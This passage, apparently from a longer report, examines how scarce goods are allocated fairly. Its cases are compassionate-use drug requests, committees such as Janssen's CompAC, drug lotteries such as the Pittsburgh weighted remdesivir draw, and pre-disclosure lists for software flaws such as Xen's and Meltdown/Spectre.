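Publicity is a poor way to choose among patients, though, because it rewards wealth and connections even more directly than first come, first served does. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University (NYU) and one of the few people who defended Chimerix in public, wrote: "Josh is cute as can be. He owns a puppy". Caplan added that the boy had vocal parents who came across well on television, and a famous hospital that knew which drugs companies were developing. An older patient with the same infection and an overworked doctor could have had an equally strong claim. Chimerix had also received requests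 from people who had politicians plead for them.

The success of one campaign also encourages others. *Compassionate Use Requests Complicate Drug Development* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2014) reports that hundreds of patients turned to social media to press for similar access. Public attention is scarce too, so most of them could not have expected a result like Josh's. During the campaign, Plotkin was determined to get the drug or destroy the company, but he later came to think that he also had a duty to the children who might have lost their chance of treatment if Chimerix had gone out of business.

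### A committee that did not know the patients' names

At the time, companies usually decided such requests ad hoc, and personal connections could affect the outcome, as Mullard reported. In 2015 Janssen, the drug business of Johnson & Johnson, tried another method for daratumumab, a new drug for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It asked Caplan's department at NYU to set up the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, or CompAC. Janssen expected many requests, but the drug was difficult to make and the trials had priority for the supply. *A Pilot Experiment in Responding to Individual Patient Requests for Compassionate Use* (Caplan, Bateman-House and Waldstreicher, 2019) reported the results.

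The committee began with ten members from five countries, who included doctors, ethicists and patient representatives. Caplan and his deputy chaired it without pay and had no vote. Each week three members voted, one from each group. The other members did not learn who would vote until the day before, which left little time for lobbying. The committee promised an answer within five business days and decided all six emergency requests within one.

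Doctors applied on a standard form. Janssen's medical staff first screened out requests if the drug seemed unsafe for the patient, if the patient had not tried every approved treatment, or if the patient could join a trial or a larger access programme. The remaining requests went to CompAC without the patient's name, country, sex, race or ethnicity, or the doctor's name. CompAC's members could see the patient's age and medical history, and whether anyone depended solely on the patient for money or care.

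CompAC rejected a lottery and first come, first served because of weaknesses that Persad and colleagues had also found. Its members gave priority to patients if the drug was unlikely to harm them, there was evidence that it might work for them, and they were strong enough to tolerate it and improve for a reasonable time. This approach is close to the principle of prognosis and tends to favour healthier patients. More than 80% of the patients the committee approved could still walk and look after themselves.

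CompAC used other considerations only to break ties when there was too little of the drug. It favoured the younger patient if the difference in age was large, so a 43-year-old would come before an 85-year-old, but a 54-year-old would not come before a 56-year-old. Patients with sole responsibility for dependants got some preference, as did those who had previously taken part in a clinical trial, as a form of reciprocity. The committee later added patients who had suffered for a long time without relief. It refused to consider marriage, employment, insurance or criminal records, and some members cited the Seattle dialysis committee as a warning. But Seattle had also counted dependants, and CompAC's narrower version of that rule still made a patient's chance depend partly on whether other people needed her.

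Johnson & Johnson's infographic *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee* gives the results for 19 months. Janssen received 324 requests, not counting a few that doctors withdrew, and screened out 144. It excluded 62 of these because the drug's risks outweighed its benefits or were unknown, 56 because the patient had another option such as a trial or an approved treatment, and 26 for other reasons such as missing data. CompAC reviewed the remaining 180 and recommended 163 for approval. Janssen approved those, plus two more after the patients' doctors sent information the committee wanted.

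In all, 165 of the 324 patients (51%) got approval. The FDA's 99% approval rate covers only requests that have already passed this kind of screening, so the difference between the two figures gives some idea of how much a company decides before a regulator is involved. The comparison is rough because most of the requests to Janssen came from outside the United States, and because some of the patients it screened out had better options or had died. Although the committee was independent, whether a patient got the drug depended mostly on how Janssen read the medical criteria. Janssen's screening removed 144 requests, while the committee's votes left only 15 patients without the drug.

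The pilot was a weak test of how to ration a scarce drug, because the shortage soon ended. The FDA approved daratumumab in November 2015, less than five months after the start of the period the results cover, and the committee hardly ever needed its tie-breakers. When the shortage was at its worst, the committee sometimes faced the harder choice of whether to refuse a patient who was not an ideal candidate and save the dose in case a more promising one applied the following week. It did save some doses this way early on. Saving doses can increase the total benefit, but it means refusing a current patient for someone who may never apply.

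CompAC also never learned how its patients had fared. Janssen could report only how many doctors had asked for more of the drug, which roughly indicates how many patients were still alive and apparently benefiting. So the committee could not check whether the patients it had judged most likely to benefit actually did.

Janssen kept the final decision throughout, and it also pays the university to organise and staff the committees, according to NYU Langone Health's *Division of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committees*. When the pilot began, some observers suspected that the company wanted to pass on legal responsibility or improve its image. *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* reports that an outside firm later concluded that the committee had assessed requests equitably, but MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan, who wrote it, work for Johnson & Johnson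 and NYU. The company now handles most requests internally and asks CompAC for help with unusual ones. The committee also reviews the company's access plan for each new drug. This gives it influence over the criteria, which the pilot's figures suggest matter more than the votes, but patients with ordinary requests no longer get an independent decision.

### The duty to publish a policy

In BioCentury's *Lessons from a compassionate use firestorm* (2024), Caplan looked back on how the Hardy campaign had changed companies' policies and the law. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, companies developing drugs for serious diseases have had to publish how they deal with requests for expanded access. The policy must include contact details, how to apply, the general criteria, how long the company expects to take to acknowledge a request, and a link to the public register of trials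 for any access programme. Under a 2017 law, a company must publish its policy when it starts a phase 2 or phase 3 trial, or within 15 days of the drug receiving one of several designations for faster review, whichever comes first.

This partly meets the publicity condition that Daniels and Sabin set for a fair process, because a doctor can find out whom to ask and what the company will consider. But a company can comply by publishing a policy of refusing everyone, and the policy doesn't have to include an appeal, the reasons for individual refusals or the number of patients refused. Some companies do more than the law requires. The policy published by Johnson & Johnson (2025) still allows for review by CompAC, and the company's page *Pre-approval access by the numbers* shows how many patients it has given access each year since 2015. Readers still can't tell how generous the company is without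 also knowing how many patients applied.

### The Right to Try Act

Some campaigners blamed the FDA for keeping drugs from dying patients. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian organisation, promoted laws in 41 states to let such patients bypass the agency, and Congress passed a federal Right to Try Act in 2018. Under the act, a patient with a life-threatening disease who has run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial may take an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains that the drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing in humans, and still be in development. The act also limits how the FDA can use data on these patients' outcomes, so future patients may learn less from their experience.

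Companies have hardly used the Right to Try Act. They reported supplying 12 drugs under it from 2018 to 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024, according to the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*. The FDA does not publish how many patients took them. President Trump has repeatedly claimed that the act saved thousands of lives, but the White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only "a handful of reported cases".

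The 99% approval rate largely explains why. The act removed a step at which the FDA almost never stopped anyone, and it left companies as free to refuse as before. Alison Bateman-House, CompAC's deputy chair, points out that large companies also have little reason to avoid the FDA, because they will soon need its approval to sell the drug. They may even want its review, because the FDA can use confidential data from other patients to change a treatment plan before anyone gets hurt.

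The act may still have helped indirectly. Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute who supported the act but now thinks it failed, credits it with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its form. Applications rose after 2018, which fits his account, but the pandemic makes it hard to tell why.

### Patients whose doctors never ask

Even a fair review can't help a patient whose doctor doesn't apply. In a survey of 238 community oncologists that FactCheck.org cites, only 46% had tried to use expanded access. A patient's chance of getting an unapproved drug may therefore depend on which doctor treats her.

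CompAC found signs of the same problem. Most of the requests it reviewed came from a small number of doctors, and the number per country varied widely. About 89% of the requests came from Europe, and none came from Latin America or the Asia-Pacific region. Part of this had innocent explanations, such as a separate access programme in the United States and Janssen's timetable for seeking approval elsewhere. But the form was in English, and some doctors may not have known they could apply. When CompAC's members looked at the information that had been hidden from them, they saw no sign that their decisions had favoured one sex or nationality, but hiding it could not help patients whose doctors never sent a request.

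It is harder to establish whether race makes a difference. Outcomes in multiple myeloma vary by race, and CompAC's members disagreed about whether to ask for patients' race. They decided not to, partly because the law in some countries barred Janssen from asking. The people voting on a request don't need to know the patient's race, but unless someone records it, nobody can discover that patients of one race are missing. The FDA's national tables don't settle the question either, because they break down applications by year, type and reviewing centre, but not by race, income or distance from a hospital.

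Expanded access may not help patients who live far from a large hospital, even though the regulations accept distance from a trial site as a reason for needing it. Daratumumab, for example, required repeated, lengthy infusions at a qualified medical centre, so a patient who lived too far away to join the trial could have had the same trouble getting to her treatment.

Income complicates eligibility for expanded access, which is for patients with no satisfactory alternative. A patient may be unable to afford an approved drug that her insurer won't cover. If companies count that drug as an alternative, she gets neither treatment. If they don't, insurers have a reason to refuse to cover approved drugs and send patients to companies for free experimental ones.

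## Drug lotteries: giving scarce medicines by chance

Janssen's committee, CompAC, judged each patient's case to decide who should get a scarce drug. Other companies, and later a group of hospitals, instead drew names after doctors had checked who qualified.

### Betaseron and the first HIV protease inhibitors

In the summer of 1993, the FDA approved Betaseron, the first drug shown to work against multiple sclerosis. About 100,000 Americans had the form of the disease it could treat, but that year's supply would cover only 12,000 to 20,000 of them, according to the Roanoke Times' *MS Patients Angered by Plan for Drug Lottery* (1993). The drug works much less well if patients stop and start, so giving more people an occasional supply would not have helped.

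The distributor, Berlex Laboratories, held a lottery, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Lottery Set Up for Dispensing New MS Drug*. Neurologists registered their patients by 15 September, and a computer then put the names in random order, ignoring age, address and income. Berlex charged patients according to their means, and some paid nothing. Arthur Caplan, who later chaired CompAC, called the plan "commendable". Lewin (1994), in *Experimental Drug is Prize In a Highly Unusual Lottery*, reported that 67,000 people entered, so between 18% and 30% could start treatment at once. The rest kept their place in the order, and Berlex expected to have enough of the drug for everyone by 1995.

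The draw ignored income, but a high place did not guarantee treatment because some winners still needed an insurer to pay. BioCentury's *Conflicting interests intersect on Betaseron* (1994) reported first-year sales of only about $4 million, which Berlex's parent company blamed on problems with insurance reimbursement.

In 1995, Hoffmann-La Roche held a lottery for the unapproved drug Invirase, the first of a new class of HIV drugs called protease inhibitors. Alberto Avendano, a patients' representative from the National Association of People With AIDS, had proposed the lottery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New AIDS Drug to Be Offered Via Lottery* (1995). It offered 2,280 places to Americans whose earlier antiviral treatment had failed, and doctors had a month to register patients, as the Pink Sheet's *Roche's Invirase (saquinavir) expanded access lottery to be managed by Parexel*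 reported. Demand was so high that by September Roche had announced a second draw for 2,000 more places, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hoffman-LaRoche Expands Lottery for AIDS Drug* (1995).

Sharp (1997), in *Call To Arms*, objected that the lotteries were far too small. Merck and Abbott had each offered about 1,500 places for their protease inhibitors, whereas earlier access programmes had supplied a single HIV drug to between 12,000 and 32,000 people. Sharp, an AIDS patient, did not believe that the drugs were hard to make, because pharmacies sometimes had unlimited supplies within 72 hours of approval. Companies build up stock before a launch, so these supplies don't prove that there had been enough a few months earlier, but some of the stock probably existed while patients were still waiting. A lottery can fairly divide whatever a company offers, even if the company could have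 offered more.

### Novartis's worldwide draw for Zolgensma

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling a child's muscles. Zolgensma, a gene therapy from the Swiss company Novartis, replaces the missing gene with a single dose. It cost $2.1 million when the FDA approved it in 2019, making it the world's most expensive drug. The treatment becomes less effective and riskier as a baby gets older, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Real life Hunger Games* (2022).

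Novartis offered 50 free doses for the first half of 2020 and up to 100 for the whole year (Novartis, 2020). A child had to be under two, have a genetically confirmed diagnosis and be a citizen or legal resident of a country that had not approved the drug. The type of SMA, the onset of symptoms and any earlier treatment did not affect eligibility. The child's doctor applied, and the health authority in the country of treatment had to agree. Every two weeks an outside firm held a draw without knowing who the children were. Children who were not selected entered the next draw automatically if they were still medically eligible.

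Every child in a given draw had the same chance, but children who were in more draws had a better chance over the whole programme. Fifty doses in six months come to about four per draw. If the pool always held 100 children, a baby who stayed in it for 13 draws would have had about a 41% chance of treatment, while a child who turned two after only two draws would have had about 8%. Children who were diagnosed early and whose doctors acted quickly therefore still had an advantage.

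Patient groups welcomed the free doses but disliked the draw. SMA Europe, which represents them, called a health lottery "an inappropriate way" to meet the need. The health ministers of Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland also objected, though they accepted that the company was free to hold one, according to NL Times' *Health ministers angered by Novartis plan to raffle off expensive medication* (2020). *Allokation von einmalig zu applizierenden Arzneimitteln bei Kindern in globalen Compassionate Use-Programmen* (Miller, 2022) lists further complaints: that the draw made families see one another as rivals, that outsiders could not check it, and that it let the company avoid responsibility. In Daily Sabah's *A lottery of lives for SMA patients* (2020), one mother said she thought a lottery was wrong, but that "at least Novartis is doing something".

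Novartis replied that it had one licensed factory, and that trials and countries where the drug was approved or close to approval came first. An independent committee that included doctors, bioethicists and patient advocates had advised on the programme, and random selection avoided favouring any child or country. The company also promised to consider changes. According to Citeline's *Novartis ‘Urgently’ Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program*, its subsidiary AveXis warned at a conference that bad press could lead other gene therapy makers to offer no such programmes. Limited capacity explains why there were only 100 doses, but Novartis still had to justify giving every eligible child the same chance of one.

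Miller argues that it could have applied better criteria before drawing lots. He would give priority to children whose families had been willing to join a trial of the drug, then to children with no other treatment, and use a lottery only among children whose claims were still equal. The first rule would have helped almost nobody, because the trials took place in the United States, where children could already get the drug. Under the second, Miller would have sent the doses outside Europe, because nusinersen, an older SMA drug that doctors inject repeatedly into the spinal fluid, was already on sale in Europe.

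That rule is quick to apply and hard to cheat, since anyone can check whether a country has approved nusinersen. But Zolgensma had to be given at a trained centre, and countries without other treatments are less likely to have one. Miller also notes that some poorer countries can't diagnose the disease genetically. So even if Novartis had adopted his second rule, many of the neediest children might never have entered the pool.

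### How the Pittsburgh lottery worked

A weighted lottery can take account of such differences without excluding anyone. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in western Pennsylvania expected to run short of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) set out a lottery with three weights, and the hospitals soon added a fourth. A patient's chance of getting the drug was

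*b* × (1 + 0.25*d* + 0.25*w* − 0.5*e* − 0.5*v*)

Here *b* is the baseline chance, which is the number of courses of treatment divided by the number of patients expected to qualify before the next delivery. Each of the other letters is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it doesn't:

- *d*: the patient lives in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, meaning one in the worst three tenths of an official index of deprivation.
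- *w*: the patient is an essential worker, such as a nurse, bus driver or grocery clerk.
- *e*: the patient is likely to die within a year from another, end-stage illness.
- *v*: the patient is already on a ventilator or a machine that adds oxygen to the blood.

White, McCreary and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, give the example of a nurse's aide from a poor neighbourhood. If the baseline chance of getting the drug is 50%, his chance is 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%. A computer picks a number from 1 to 100, and he gets the drug if the number is 75 or lower.

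The weights draw on several of the principles that Persad and colleagues described, and Persad helped design the lottery. Essential workers got a higher chance because they kept others safe and supplied (instrumental value) and took risks to do so (reciprocity). Patients near the end of life got a lower chance because they had less to gain. The hospitals also lowered the chance for patients on ventilators when evidence emerged that remdesivir was less likely to help them. The increase for poor neighbourhoods was meant to reduce an existing inequality, since COVID-19 had killed 242 of every 100,000 people in very poor populations and 104 in better-off ones. Pennsylvania's guidelines did not let hospitals consider race directly.

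The formula has two odd effects. Unlike the chances in Broome's weighted lottery, those in Pittsburgh don't have to add up to the number of courses available. Because more patients had their chances raised than lowered, the hospitals could expect to award a few per cent more courses than they had. They also set the baseline slightly high so that no drug would go unused, and they had none left for the last three days of the shortage. If the hospitals subtracted both cuts from the chance of a dying patient on a ventilator, she would have no chance at all, although the lottery was supposed to give every eligible patient some chance.

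The procedure did not depend on doctors asking for the drug, as expanded access does. Each day an automated report listed newly admitted patients who had tested positive, and a central team phoned their doctors to check who was eligible. One academic hospital had received the whole supply, which the health system then shared among 21 hospitals. The staff who ran the draw could not see patients' demographic details. Patients could appeal if the team had got a fact about them wrong, but they could not appeal the weights.

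### Whether disadvantaged patients received more

White and colleagues evaluated 24 days of shortage, during which 93 patients were eligible for 55 courses. They compared each group's average chance of getting a course with its chance in an unweighted lottery.

| Group | Patients | Unweighted chance | Weighted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhood | 41 | 48% | 57% |
| Essential worker | 19 | 47% | 60% |
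| Likely to die within a year | 8 | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or oxygenation machine | 16 | 70% | 57% |

This mostly confirms that the staff applied the formula. Comparing who got the drug is a better test, but the sample was too small to give a clear result. The odds of treatment for patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods were 1.2 times those of other patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 2.74, so the draw may have left them anywhere from much worse off to much better off. The hospitals allocated the drug to 61% of Black patients and 59% of White patients.

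A second lottery in the same health system provides clearer evidence. In December 2021 the system was due to receive 450 doses of tixagevimab with cilgavimab, an antibody treatment that helps prevent COVID-19 in people with weak immune systems. More than 200,000 patients might have qualified, so the hospitals restricted the draw to the 10,834 with the weakest immune systems. The 1,800 of these who lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries each, and the rest got one.

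*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) compares the lottery's result with 10,000 simulated draws in which everyone had one entry. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 29% of the doses, against an average of 17% in the simulations. About 2.0% of all eligible people from those neighbourhoods received the injection, compared with 1.0% of other eligible people, a difference too large to put down to luck.

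But only 125 of the 450 winners received the injection. Another 181 declined it, and 86 didn't answer repeated calls. Black patients won 41 doses, about nine more than an unweighted draw would have given them on average, but only three of those 41 winners received the drug, compared with 118 of 402 White winners. Staff had more trouble reaching Black winners by telephone, a smaller share of those they reached agreed, and more had become ineligible, for instance by catching COVID-19. Of all eligible Black patients, 0.4% received the drug, about a third of the rate for White patients. Three people are too few for a precise comparison, but the extra entries clearly didn't make up for the losses after the draw, even though the hospitals had already arranged transport, 22 injection sites and plain-language explanations.

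### What a lottery can teach the giver

A lottery also lets the giver measure what a scarce good does. When doctors choose who gets a drug, the treated patients usually differ from the others in ways that affect their recovery. With a random draw, only chance differences remain, so the giver can compare winners and losers much as a clinical trial does. White and Angus (2020), in *A Proposed Lottery System to Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Medications*, suggested that each US state hold one central lottery and record every patient's outcome. *Lottery for Insufficient Drugs Allocation* explains that the records would include patients who did not get the drug, to provide a comparison group for the winners.

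A weighted lottery makes a drug's effect harder to measure, but researchers can still measure it by comparing patients who had the same chance of getting the drug. Suppose a useless drug is allocated by lottery among two groups of 100 patients. In the healthier group, each patient has a 50% chance of getting the drug, and 10% die. In the sicker group, each has a 25% chance, and 40% die. On average, 15 of the 75 treated patients die (20%), compared with 35 of the 125 untreated patients (28%). The drug seems to save lives because sicker patients were less likely to get it. Comparing patients within each group avoids this error, because the death rate there is the same with or without the drug.

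Researchers must also compare everyone who won with everyone who lost, whether or not the winners took the drug. The 125 people who accepted the antibody injection may have been more careful about their health than those who declined. Counting all 450 winners avoids this bias but makes any benefit harder to detect, because most of them never had the injection. Neither Pittsburgh evaluation reported whether winners stayed healthier, and 93 patients would have been too few to detect any but a very large effect. Everyone in the antibody draw was also offered the drug within about two months, so winners could be compared with losers only during that time.

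Using a lottery this way raises a question of consent. Pittsburgh's review committee did not require written consent for the remdesivir draw because the draw's main purpose was to share out the drug. That justification requires an existing shortage, so a company that cut the number of places to get a better comparison group could not use it. An AI developer with 200 qualified applicants and staff to supervise only 50 could draw names and later count the software flaws that winners and losers had fixed. If it could supervise all 200 but still held a draw, it would be withholding access for research and would need to justify that separately.

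### Need, disputed weights and cheating

Every one of these lotteries began with a medical test, which weakens the objection that chance ignores need. In the antibody draw, the test excluded about 95% of the people who might have qualified before anyone drew a name. According to *Lottery or Triage*, a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* during the pandemic recommended random selection only among patients with similar prognoses. The objection does succeed against the Zolgensma draw, because Novartis gave a child who was already taking nusinersen the same chance as one with no treatment, although the company could easily have asked about existing treatment.

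Weighting the lottery meets part of this objection, but the weights can be disputed too. The Pittsburgh policy explains why essential workers should have a better chance, but not why the increase should be 25% instead of 10% or 60%. The same health system raised the chances of people from poor neighbourhoods by a quarter in its first lottery and doubled them in its second. The hospitals also revised the list of factors, and by June 2020 they had raised the chances of pregnant patients, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2024). Mild weights do less damage if the numbers are wrong. In the first lottery, the odds between a patient from a poor neighbourhood and an otherwise similar patient from a richer one were about 56 to 44, well within the range in which Piller thinks a weighted lottery is fair.

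How easily people can cheat depends on what the weights measure. Miller worries that if urgency determined who got Zolgensma, doctors would exaggerate how sick their patients were, as some German doctors did to get their patients organs. The Pittsburgh remdesivir lottery was similarly vulnerable because a patient's own doctor judged whether she was likely to die within a year, and a yes halved her chance of getting the drug. White and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements may have been biased or inaccurate. An address is much harder to fake, but it gives less information about the person. In the antibody draw, 55% of eligible Black patients lived outside the disadvantaged neighbourhoods and so got only one entry.

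## Early warning of software flaws: who is told before the public

Drug companies that held lotteries had too few doses for everyone who qualified. By contrast, people who find a flaw in widely used software can tell as many people as they like, but each person they tell makes it more likely that an attacker will hear of the flaw before users have fixed it.

The usual practice is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the discoverer reports the flaw privately to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers write a fix and send it in confidence to a chosen group, which prepares during a period of secrecy called an *embargo*. On an agreed date, the maintainers publish the flaw and the fix. Aspen Digital traces the practice to the late 1980s. Before then, some researchers published flaws immediately and some companies denied the flaws existed. Aspen Digital wants similar rules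 for access to AI models that are good at hacking.

Early notice lets a company that sells the software have a tested update ready on the day of publication, which protects all its customers. If the rules allow it, a company that runs the software can use the notice to repair its own machines while everyone else's are still exposed.

### The Xen Project and the flaw of 2012

Xen is free software that lets a cloud provider divide one computer into many virtual ones, called guests, and rent them to different customers. A flaw in Xen may let one customer access another's data, so the project keeps a list of organisations that it tells about flaws before the public. Its first policy, *Security vulnerability process* (2011), planned one working week for writing a fix and two more for the organisations on the list to prepare. To join the list, hosting companies and other users had to be "large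 scale", which meant roughly 300,000 guests or more, although the project would consider other well-established organisations case by case. The discoverer of a flaw had the final say on when it was made public, because the project could not stop anyone from publishing and did not want to discourage reports.

On 9 April 2012, a discoverer reported a serious flaw that also affected other systems, including Windows. The project's security team told the list on 17 April and planned to publish on 1 May. *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012) gives the team's account of what followed. On 28 April, one member of the list asked for a delay. When the team refused, the member exaggerated how many other members agreed with it and pressured the employers of people on the team. Thirteen hours before publication, the member appealed to the discoverer's employer. The discoverer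 then requested a delay, and the team decided that its policy obliged it to agree. The public learned of the flaw on 12 June, six weeks later than planned.

The secret had begun to leak by then. From 3 May, people outside the list asked the team about a problem they had heard of, but the team could give them little more than a reference number and a date. Jackson complained in a personal post, Xen Project's *Security vulnerabilities*, that large corporations had kept most users exposed for months to a bug first discovered in 2006.

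The delay did have one benefit. On 18 May the team realised that its original fix was incomplete, and it later sent the list a simpler and safer one. If the team had published on 1 May, users would have installed the incomplete fix. But nobody knew this when the member was lobbying for more time.

The project took more than 13 years to change the rule that had made the lobbying worthwhile. Beulich (2025) proposed in December that once the people on the list have been told about a flaw, only the security team should be able to change the date, so that members gain nothing by pressing the discoverer to change it. The new rule took effect in January 2026.

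### Who gains from an embargo

The team had also received a request from a cloud provider that seemed too small to qualify. When Jackson opened the rules to public discussion, Goirand, who had a small hosting company, called the size threshold anti-competitive in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (2012). He asked about the hosts not on the list: "They can be hacked and die, while the big ones are safe?"

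George Dunlap, a Xen developer, argued that list members should not decide how long an embargo lasts, because a longer one makes their work easier but leaves the majority outside the list worse off. He preferred a list of only software vendors, who would want a short embargo because their customers could not install the fix until it ended. Matt Wilson of Amazon, a large cloud provider, replied that vendors' updates alone would not protect everyone. He argued that hosts who repair their machines early also protect their customers, and those customers' own customers. He wanted to minimise the time between a flaw becoming public and users being safe from it.

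Dunlap objected that users are at risk from the day they install flawed software, because attackers search for unpublished flaws too. He suggested adding up the risk over every day until the last user has the fix:

total risk = Σ *p*ₜ × *n*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of an attack on day *t*, and *n*ₜ is the number of users still exposed on that day.

Suppose 100,000 machines have a flaw and every owner takes three days to install a fix. If the project publishes at once, the machines are exposed to a publicly known flaw for a total of 300,000 machine-days. If it tells the owners of 40,000 machines two weeks early and lets them install the fix, public exposure falls by 120,000 machine-days, but the flaw remains on machines for 960,000 machine-days while it is still secret. Early warning reduces total risk only if a day of public exposure is more than eight times as dangerous as a day of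 secret exposure.

That may well be true, since publication tells every attacker where to look. But even if it is, the owners of the other 60,000 machines are worse off, because they have the same three days of public exposure as before, plus two weeks of secret exposure. This can change if their software vendor uses the two weeks to prepare an update for them. That is a good reason to tell vendors early, but it doesn't apply to a host that only repairs its own machines.

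A longer list also raises the risk of a leak before the public is told. Alan Cox, a Linux developer, recalled that Linux had decided years earlier not to give service providers early notice, partly because more recipients meant more leaks and partly because nobody could write a fair rule. He also warned that providers left off the list might stop reporting flaws to the project and share them among themselves. Restricting the list to big companies doesn't make it safe. Dunlap pointed out that one large member could be a greater risk than several tiny ones, because more of its employees are likely to hear the secret. The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska, in *Security discussion* (2012), doubted that many people on the list would resist a seven-figure bribe.

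### From a size threshold to published criteria

In August 2012, the project asked its community to rate four options. Xen Project's *Disclosure process poll results* gives the 33 votes:

| Who gets early notice | Excellent | Happy | Unhappy | Terrible | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people needed to write the fix | 3 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Software vendors | 8 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Vendors and a few selected users | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
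| Vendors and a wide set of users | 11 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Support for telling only a few selected users, the option closest to the existing rule, came mainly from large service providers. Some opponents of the wide list thought it unfair to tell any users early, while others apparently thought it let in too many. The poll was small and its respondents followed the project closely, but the results made it hard to present the size threshold as the community's choice. Stabellini (2012) also raised a commercial objection in *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, asking why any customer would choose a host that was not among the members, whose names the project published.

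The project's lead developers unanimously approved the wide list in 2013, according to Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*. Hosts and vendors of any size can now join if they offer a genuine service to the public. Under Xen Project's *Security policy*, a paid service counts as genuine only if it has customers. A free software project with two or three developers, each working three or four hours a week, will very probably qualify, but one developer who spends a few hours a month probably won't. Organisations that run Xen only for themselves still need 300,000 guests. A hospital that keeps its records on Xen would have to wait for publication while a tiny web host got early notice, even if the flaw could do more harm there than at the host.

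The new criteria proved hard to apply in the autumn of 2014, when the project was keeping secret a flaw, XSA-108, that could let one customer read another's data. Some hosts had warned their customers of reboots, so outsiders could tell that something was wrong. The project added 27 organisations to the list between 26 September and 1 October, the day it published the flaw. *Security policy ambiguities* (Xen Project Security Team, 2014) describes how the team searched applicants' websites to find out whether they used Xen at all. The team mostly waived the requirement for a security policy statement because nobody could tell what counted as one. Open criteria had let small hosts in, but the rush to join came when the secret was most valuable and the team had the least time to check applicants.

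Since 2015, organisations have had to apply on a public mailing list and link to web pages that prove they offer a service, use Xen and accept reports of security problems. The team can't accept incomplete applications. In March 2015, for example, it publicly asked one applicant for the page that explained how to get a price quote. Rejected applicants can appeal through the project's ordinary governance. About 75 organisations are now on the list.

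These rules largely satisfy two of Daniels and Sabin's conditions for a fair process, publicity and appeals. Enforcement is weaker because Xen's licence allows anyone who receives a fix to pass it on, so the project can't sue a member who does so early. It can only remove the member from the list, and only if it can identify them.

The team must also follow its rules when an applicant is powerful. In 2021 the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, asked to join the Xen predisclosure list because it warns other organisations about flaws. Jackson (2021), in *Follow-up on ANSSI request to join Xen predisclosure list*, replied that ANSSI fitted none of the published categories and that the team had no discretion to waive them. A French company that builds on Xen then proposed a new category for national computer emergency teams, which could use early notice to decide what to fix first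 on government networks. In the discussion that followed, Schulz (2021), in *Suggested changes to the admission policy of the vulnerability pre-disclosure list*, argued that such teams were trusted and used to keeping secrets. Beulich asked what good the notice would do if an agency couldn't pass it on to the organisations it protected, and suspected that the agency would pass it on anyway. The current policy still has no such category. If the team could make exceptions, it might have admitted ANSSI, but it would then have found it harder to refuse the next government.

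### Installing a fix while others wait

The 2012 discussion left open whether members could install fixes during an embargo. In 2014, some hosting companies on the list installed the fix for XSA-108 before it became public, while others waited because they thought the policy forbade it. Jackson apologised for his part in the unclear wording, which had led some members to accuse others of breaking the embargo.

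Beulich had argued in 2012 that members should use early notice only to prepare, since installing fixes early gave some companies an unfair advantage. A ban on early installation would have been hard to enforce. Ian Campbell, another Xen developer, asked how anyone would detect a violation, apart from noticing that a host had rebooted its machines for "routine maintenance". A ban would also have left members' customers exposed for longer, without making anyone else safer unless early fixes revealed the flaw.

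Under the rules that Xen Project (2015) announced, members may install a fix before publication in most cases. The security team states in each confidential notice whether they may, and forbids it only if the repaired system would behave differently in a way that could help someone work out the flaw. This head start makes it more important that any genuine host can join. A small host that never applies, perhaps because it has never heard of the list, is still exposed while its competitors are protected.

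### Meltdown and Spectre

A small host could read Xen's rules and apply for early warning, but it had no such option in 2017, when researchers found the processor flaws later named Meltdown and Spectre. These flaws let a program read memory it should not have been able to access, including passwords and, on some shared machines, other customers' data. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre also affected those of AMD and Arm. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, told the three chipmakers on 1 June 2017. They eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later.

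Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and several Linux companies heard early enough to prepare fixes. In January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had also told Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. American officials learned of the flaws from the news. Some security experts worried that the Chinese government could have heard of them first, though no evidence emerged that anyone had misused the information. Smaller cloud companies such as Joyent learned of the flaws when the public did, and Joyent's technology chief complained that others had a six-month head start. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December.

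The secret came out early because Linux developers work in public, not because the group was large. Outsiders noticed that the developers were rushing through a major change without fully explaining it. On 26 December an AMD engineer hinted at the flaw by explaining on a public mailing list why AMD's processors didn't need the change. The technology site The Register reported the flaw on 2 January, and the companies disclosed it the next day, six days ahead of schedule.

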